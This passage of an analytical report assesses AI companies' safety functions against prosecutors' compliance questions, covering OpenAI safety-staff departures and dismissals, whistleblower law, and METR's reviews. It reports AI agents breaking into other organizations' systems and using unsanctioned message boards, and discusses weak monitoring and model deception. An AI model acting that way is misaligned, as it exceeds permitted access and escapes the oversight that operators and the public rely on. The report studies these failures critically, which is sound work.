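| Staff | The backgrounds of colleagues he met | The company lacks experience with high-hazard work |
| Safety failures | What he saw or read about particular incidents | Trial and error guarantees more of them |
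| Reform | Staff were too busy to consider major changes | Pressure for safety has to come from outside |

OpenAI's conduct that week supports both sides. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that the company had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that it had also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' behavior. Canceling a launch is the kind of decision prosecutors look for when they ask whether a control function has ever stopped anything. Robinson could answer that a company that repeatedly discovers dangerous behavior late and then stops is still working by trial and error.

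His own team apparently had some resources. On September 10, less than a month before the essay appeared, he was advertising for a safety transparency editor. This suggests that OpenAI had not frozen the team's hiring, and perhaps that he decided to leave quite suddenly.

### Other explanations for the departures

A better offer is an obvious alternative explanation for a departure. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for the same researchers. Their moves suggest that they still wanted to work on safety and preferred to do it elsewhere, but they may have been drawn by Anthropic's research, its pay or old friends there. Someone who takes a good offer may also have a grievance, because unhappy people are more likely to answer a recruiter. A complaint is more convincing if it was written before the recruiter first called than if it was written after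 the offer was signed.

After Robinson's essay, some readers suspected that money had made resigning easy. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) quotes one who wanted everyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they owned and had sold. This is sensible, since what departing staff say may affect the value of those shares. But wealth better explains how someone can afford to leave than why they want to. Engineers who build products own shares too, so money alone would not make safety staff leave faster than colleagues who joined at the same time.

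Departing staff may also give up money. Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Coxon may have given up unvested stock when he left Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This suggests that both men were sincere, though it doesn't show that they were right about AI.

Some departures reflect a disagreement about what kind of company OpenAI should be. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, the great majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that most of them preferred a conventional startup, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. Those who wanted a slower and more cautious company lost. Executives are entitled to choose a strategy that their safety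 researchers dislike, so a prosecutor would be wrong to treat every such resignation as a sign of a failed control function. The resignations would be stronger evidence if the dispute had been about ignoring a legal duty or misleading a regulator.

Other departures were already scheduled. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave at OpenAI was due to end in the summer of 2024 anyway. Someone who compared staff lists from January and December of that year would have counted him as a loss.

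Reorganization can cause resignations or merely coincide with them. Brundage left as OpenAI closed his team. The next month Campbell, who had worked with him, wrote that she could not see a place to continue the same kind of work at OpenAI. Her account is consistent with a reorganization that removed a job, but it doesn't show whether executives closed the team because they disliked its advice. A list of the members' projects and what happened to each would be more informative than the word "reorganization".

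People outside the safety teams also left OpenAI. Mira Murati and Bob McGrew, two of the executives involved in refusing Superalignment's requests for chips, left in September 2024. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* reports another wave of executive departures in 2026, which left Brockman running the company's daily operations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes Bakalar's exit that August as the latest in a string of departures by safety leaders, but some of those departures may be part of a wider turnover of senior staff.

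Comparing departure rates for safety staff and other researchers would be a better test than any interview of whether the problem was specific to the safety teams. If 14 of 30 safety researchers and 93 of 200 other researchers with similar seniority and equity left OpenAI in 2024, both groups lost about 47 percent of their people and the problem was company-wide. If only 30 of the 200 left, the safety group lost people at about three times the rate of the others. Generous offers to AI researchers in general would not explain that gap, though offers aimed at safety specialists might.

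Exit interviews could further narrow down why people left, though those who want a good reference tend to give bland answers. Their emails from earlier months are likely to be franker. If nine of the 14 had complained in writing about refused compute before they looked for other jobs, that would be good evidence that they left because of the shortage. If nobody had mentioned it until after leaving, a jury would have more reason to believe the company.

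## Dismissals of safety staff and the protection of people who raise concerns

A dismissal is the company's own decision, so prosecutors can ask who made it and on what grounds, whereas they have to work out why someone resigned. At the start of October 2026, in the week that Robinson explained his resignation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. The dismissed employees and the company give different reasons.

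### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its internal records of that summer's Hugging Face breach. Two of the three fired employees had worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. The reasons in this table come from their posts on X, as described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026).

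| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for the outside investigators | How he communicated with METR |
| Mikita Balesni | Investigated the breach and worked on keeping models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email |

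Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, but that nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong or gave him anything in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang says the company gave her access to the executive's mailbox for recruiting work, and that the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to.

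On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR, and denied telling the news site The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honor its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what METR could see.

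On October 1, OpenAI said the three safety researchers it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On October 7, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. On October 9, OpenAI said publicly that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

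Employment lawyers often treat a changing explanation as a sign of pretext. OpenAI's explanation has stayed the same, which helps the company, but it is so general that little could contradict it. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That suggests some of the mishandling involved the evaluator, although OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini.

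Reports later in October gave more detail. OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had used Signal's disappearing messages to write to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

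Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three in the same week, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that OpenAI had let Redwood see records of the breach. OpenAI had therefore authorized some contact with both groups.

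The two sides disagree about whether any confidential information left the company without permission, and whether the safety views of the three influenced the decision. They may also disagree about what counts as confidential. The three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If OpenAI's rules banned sharing a document without approval, removing those details would not have made it permissible to share.

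Outsiders can't check what was in the chats, what the policies said or how many other phones OpenAI examined, and they don't know whether the three handed over their phones willingly. California restricts employers' access to personal messages, but an employer may ask for those it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The deleted messages may be permanently lost, in which case Greenblatt's memory is the only evidence of their content that doesn't come from OpenAI or the people it fired. Wang's case should be easier to settle. She has explained why she could still open the mailbox, and the mail server's log should show whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended.

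### The ECCP's questions on discipline

Prosecutors ask whether a company tells employees the actual reasons for discipline in all cases and, if not, why not. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI told him what his dismissal concerned but gave no details. A company may have good grounds for keeping details from the public, such as privacy or an unfinished investigation, but those grounds are weaker when the person asking is the employee it just fired. The ECCP does not require written reasons, but without them OpenAI would have to use other records to prove what its managers knew at the time.

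Prosecutors also ask whether the company treated similar misconduct differently. Suppose OpenAI examined 50 phones from across the company, found disappearing messages to outsiders on 12, and dismissed only the three people who had sent technical details. That would be good evidence of consistent discipline. If it had instead examined only the phones of people who worked with METR, it would have found offenders only among them, even if half the sales team also used disappearing messages. An investigator would therefore need to know how OpenAI chose which phones to check, as well as what it found on them.

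The ECCP's question about pretext concerns a company's reasons for restricting information about its disciplinary process, rather than its reasons for dismissing someone. Prosecutors ask whether the company has legal or investigative reasons for the restriction, or gave "pre-textual reasons" to protect itself from whistleblowing or outside scrutiny. A false reason for dismissal fits better under questions added in 2024, which include whether a company has an anti-retaliation policy and whether employees who reported misconduct internally were treated differently from others who took part in it.

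Another part of the ECCP could help OpenAI. Since 2023, prosecutors have asked how companies control personal phones and disappearing messages, and whether they discipline employees who break the rules or refuse access to business messages. A company that ignored disappearing messages about its models could do badly on those questions. If OpenAI had a rule on disappearing messages and enforced it against executives too, it could say that it did what the Justice Department asks.

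### The case for OpenAI and the case against it

A company must be able to enforce its confidentiality rules against safety staff, because they often see its most valuable secrets, including how unreleased models work, and exempting them would invite theft. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about spies. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. METR and Redwood had permission to study a breach, but that did not extend to receiving model designs over a private app. Someone who sets messages about those designs to disappear can't easily complain that the company assumed the worst. On this account, OpenAI dismissed three people who had each broken the rules several times, said little in order to protect their privacy and its secrets, and kept supporting outside evaluation.

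The case against OpenAI starts with who the three dismissed employees were and when they left. In a September 9 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal cited reports that the company might have limited the outside audit of the breach. Three days later, Altman promised outside evaluators more access. Within about three weeks, OpenAI had dismissed the technical contact for that audit, a second person who had investigated the breach, and a third who had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside inspection. A disappearing-message setting shows only that messages are missing, and the company may have relied on its own suspicion about what they said. On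 this account, OpenAI removed the staff most willing to help outsiders, and all the remaining staff understood why.

The timing is suggestive, but it also fits a leak investigation. Under either account, OpenAI would look first at the staff closest to METR, because people who talk to outsiders are the obvious suspects in a leak. A prosecutor would learn more from when the investigation began and who requested it. If security staff opened it on September 2, the day after The Information's article about Astra, they were probably looking for the source. The adverse account becomes much more likely if an executive asked for it the day after a heated argument about METR's access.

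Even if every dismissal was justified, the dismissals could have discouraged others from speaking, because employees respond to what they believe happened. Prosecutors ask whether a company uses practices that tend to discourage internal reporting. A short statement of which rules the three had broken, without revealing the secrets involved, might have reassured the staff who stayed.

Citing the New York Times, the House Democrats also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Ignoring a warning is not retaliation, but if either of those employees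 was among the three dismissed, investigators would have to ask whether the warning contributed to the dismissal.

### Exit agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Warren and Trahan noted in a letter to Altman that employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo said the equity he stood to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

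Vox published the terms that month. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. Vox then found his signature on company documents from April 2023 that contained it. The signature doesn't prove he read the clause, but a prosecutor would want to know who explained the documents to him. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would.

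The threat could work without being carried out, because someone who expects to lose a large part of their savings has good reason to stay quiet. The silence of people who left OpenAI before the change is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaint.

Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so being shut out of those sales can hurt them nearly as much as losing the shares. Five senators asked OpenAI to remove any terms that could be used to shut employees out, in a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity but did not say whether it would remove such terms.

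That same month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC rewards for tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms.

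The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The agency can enforce the rule against private companies, even if nobody was silenced. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees waive whistleblower rewards. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million that month over its own agreements. The SEC had announced no penalty against OpenAI by the end of 2025, but the agency seldom explains why it takes no action on a complaint, so the lack of a penalty doesn't clear the company.

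Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it (Grassley 2024). A large number would suggest that staff believed they needed permission. Zero would be harder to interpret, because employees who planned to report the company would be unlikely to ask its permission first.

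In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which is reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated. They wanted AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. This third request is the most contentious, because an employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and a wrong decision could harm the company.

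### Leopold Aschenbrenner and other disputed dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months earlier. Silicon UK reported that it was not clear at first what the two had allegedly leaked.

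Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarizes the account Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast that June. He had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. He had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and sent it to some directors after a security incident. He says the company's human resources staff gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. The alleged leak was a document on preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive.

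OpenAI told the New York Times in July that his concerns had not led to his departure. Investigators should be able to check much of this, since a formal warning normally leaves a record. A written warning for contacting directors would be very damaging to the company, because prosecutors regard direct access to the board as a strength. But if he did send out confidential plans, OpenAI could have had two motives for firing him, and the question would be whether it would have done so without the memo.

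His case resembles Balesni's. Both worked on safety, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and lost their jobs after contact with outside researchers. The similarity might show that OpenAI enforces its rules consistently, or that it has twice used them against critics. Evidence of how it treated other staff who shared documents with outsiders would help decide between these explanations.

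In early January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan for AI erotica, though the dismissal became public only in February. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI shelved the product in March. Her objection may have been right and the allegation also true, so the decision to shelve the product is weak evidence of why OpenAI fired her.

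### Comparable cases at other companies

Google had a similar dispute earlier. In December 2020 it parted with Timnit Gebru, co-head of its AI ethics team, after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. The other co-head, Margaret Mitchell, then searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell for moving confidential documents out of the company. Her case is the closest parallel to the 2026 dismissals because the alleged breach happened while she was collecting evidence for a complaint. Even if a company proves such a breach, it may have enforced the rule mainly because of the complaint.

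Frances Haugen, whom Platformer compares with the OpenAI whistleblowers, copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving Facebook (now Meta) in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the press. Reporting possible securities fraud to the SEC put her in a much stronger legal position than someone who talks only to a journalist.

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, posted an open letter in December 2023 about harmful images that an OpenAI model could produce. He said Microsoft's lawyers made him take the letter down. He later wrote to senators and the Federal Trade Commission while still working at Microsoft.

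Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. After critics raised this in mid-2024, the company said it would not enforce them against people who voiced safety concerns. As with OpenAI, prosecutors could give Anthropic credit for fixing the problem, though less than if it had acted before outsiders noticed.

### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide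 an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to people who use it.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Because this standard is demanding, OpenAI's records of similar cases would be very important. Korbak and Balesni probably held covered jobs, but it is less certain that Wang's job as a program manager was covered. They published the October 8 letter after their dismissals, so they would need to point to an earlier report.

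An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can investigate it.

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a suitable person at work. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that these employees need not prove the employer meant to retaliate. The act mainly covers companies with publicly registered securities, so it applies to Alphabet and Meta but probably did not apply to OpenAI in early October. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but under *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) it protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation.

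Section 1513(e) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly harm someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. Interfering with a person's job counts as harm. No public evidence suggests that such retaliation happened in October.

| Person told | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
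| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own manager | Yes | Yes | Only if the SEC was told too |
| California attorney general | Yes | No | Only if the SEC was told too |
| SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | No | Probably not | Only if the SEC was told too |
| Journalist | No | No | Only if the SEC was told too |

Even where a law protects people who raise concerns, it covers only reports on certain subjects. A researcher who tells the SEC that a model may deceive its operators has not reported a securities violation unless the company misled investors about that risk.

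The main gap in protection is for disclosures to journalists and evaluators. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had taken concerns about financial controls to a newspaper, because it read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's list of recipients strictly and newspapers are not on it. Evaluators are not on the list either, but the act covers reports to a "person working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct. A lawyer could argue that METR fitted that description while it was investigating the breach at OpenAI's request. The argument seems untested, and it would not work under SB 53, which requires an internal investigator to be an employee.

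Trade secrets law has a similar gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't mention evaluators. A researcher who wants to show an evaluator a worrying test result therefore needs the company's permission, which the evaluator's contract might give, or should see a lawyer first.

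Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover employees, former employees and contractors who report either a violation of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The second category would partly address the complaint in the 2024 open letter, since the danger would not have to be illegal. The bill would protect reports to federal officials, Congress and people within the company, so an employee who went only to an outside evaluator would still be at risk. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

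## What outside reviewers have found and how much they were allowed to see

Outside reviewers have less reason than a company to flatter its safety work and less reason than former employees to attack it, but they can judge only what the company shows them. The ECCP's questions about outsourced compliance work, such as who supervises the outside firm and how much it can see, address the same problem.

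Some AI safety work is outsourced in this sense. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. All four happened during tests that one outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A prosecutor would want to know who at Anthropic was supposed to check the partner's setup and whether that person had time to do it.

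METR judges a company's safety work instead of doing part of it, so it is more like an auditor than a contractor. The value of its conclusions still depends on whom it deals with and what it can see.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In late July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about the models involved, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation or its planned remedies.

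As a result, the investigation produced no findings about how OpenAI staffed or organized its safety work. It also left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, the period a prosecutor would examine first for a missed warning.

The team's first visit lasted two days, and it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that some of the agents under investigation had also been running on.

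Wijk and colleagues could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, but said it could not reconstruct the exact timing of the agents' actions within its limits on time and compute. OpenAI therefore gave outside investigators substantial compute after the breach, but this doesn't establish how much its own safety staff had before it.

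METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including into how training produced the behavior, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI wrote that it had investigated why its safeguards failed and had engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Why the safeguards failed is the question that matters most for judging a compliance function, and it was left to OpenAI and advisers it had chosen. OpenAI also drew on METR's work for its report, so where the two reports agree, a prosecutor should not treat them as independent confirmation.

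### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the harm.

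*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the section's argument on October 20. The reviewers had read the internal version of the report but had no other inside evidence, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

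Anthropic could fairly quote the conclusion in its defense, but little of the reasoning depends on the work of its safety staff. If a bank has no laundered money in its accounts because no launderer has tried to use it, a prosecutor learns nothing about its compliance department. Safety that depends on models being weak also disappears as they improve.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing how a monitor fails can help someone evade it. But people who read only the public version would have got too favorable an impression of the monitoring, and they would not have known this without METR.

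METR had more access for its work on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the February edition of the risk report, criticized Anthropic's use of a survey because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also said the company had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI fully automates research. METR wrote one version of the review for the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Prosecutors look favorably on a company that revises its report after criticism.

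Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

| Review | What METR saw | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
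| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Could redact non-public information | Some figures and most of the raw reasoning METR had quoted |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

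Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it had more power over that review than over the others. This is probably only weak evidence of openness, because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen much less that Anthropic would have had reason to hide.

### Payment, redactions and vetoes

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free access to their models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of this access at OpenAI. Free access can't pay anyone's salary, so it is a fairly weak financial tie.

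The need to be invited back is probably a stronger pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. While drafting, they were aware that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, which Wijk and colleagues edited for emphasis and tone, among other things. If this pressure has any effect, it makes METR gentler, so a prosecutor could give its criticisms slightly more weight than its praise.

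METR's main protection against misleading redactions is a statement at the top of each report, where it can tell readers whether its conclusions depended on confidential facts that the company removed. In its November assessment, METR also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible commercial reason, but outsiders can't test it.

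The statement is no help when a review is never published. To its credit, Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published in October when it could have blocked it, but readers can't know whether a company has blocked others. Readers may not learn of withdrawals either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could leave the pilot without public notice, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary. xAI is not on the list, and readers can't tell from its absence alone whether it declined, dropped out or was never asked.

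### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

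Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. Accenture, a consulting firm Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, is a harder case because the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to Accenture's clients. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture hardly depends on that work, but a financial auditor would normally have to avoid such a partnership with a client.

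A month before the terms came out, SE Gyges (2026) firmly rejected the idea that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. SE Gyges first questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

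The social ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, since most people able to evaluate a frontier model have worked with people who build them. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. A reviewer with full access but no ties to the field and no expertise would probably find less than METR did in six days.

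The point that Anthropic can revoke METR's access is stronger. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank, but a bank can't remove them. SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Expelling METR so soon after announcing its arrival would hurt Anthropic, particularly while it is trying to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could more easily narrow the team's access to a particular system, and the public might not hear about it unless METR's terms allowed METR to disclose the change.

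OpenAI has made a similar promise but has shown less progress on it. On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators more access, and later that month OpenAI signed the White House accord, which provides for an outside auditor or evaluator. The safety staff it dismissed soon afterwards, including its technical contact for METR, urged it to keep that promise. OpenAI does not appear to have announced since then that a resident team has started work. METR's six days in the summer came before the promise, so they can't count toward it.

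### The AI Safety Index

METR studies one company or incident at a time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, compares companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, mostly from public documents but also from companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points.

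| Company | Overall grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

These grades are a year old. They predate Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause and all of OpenAI's reorganizations in 2026.

In one of the six areas, governance and accountability, the experts consider whether a company's legal structure and mandate could put safety ahead of profit, whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how it has treated people who spoke up. These criteria are closer to the ECCP's questions about autonomy and retaliation than to those about funding, so a company could increase its safety budget without changing its governance grade.

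Critics commonly object that the index rewards disclosure more than performance. A company with a well-written policy that managers ignore can outscore one that treats its staff well and publishes nothing. Krawiec makes the same criticism of compliance programs, and it is stronger here because the graders can't demand internal documents as a prosecutor can. The institute can answer that companies may use the questionnaire to describe practices they haven't published. Disclosure alone also doesn't guarantee a good grade, since no company got above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control, however much it had published on the subject.

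A prosecutor could still use the index as some evidence of what other companies in the industry do. If most of its rivals had published a whistleblowing policy, a company without one would need to explain why. But a C+ summarizes opinions about public documents, and a jury might easily give it too much weight.

### What reviewers can learn about budgets and independence

Outside reviewers are best placed to find out whether a control works, and sometimes just preparing for them helps. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. That search missed some tests with internet access, and the company discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic attributes the gap in the first search to the volume of material and its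 wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A prosecutor could accept that explanation and still ask why Anthropic didn't run the wider search until it had an outside reviewer to prepare for.

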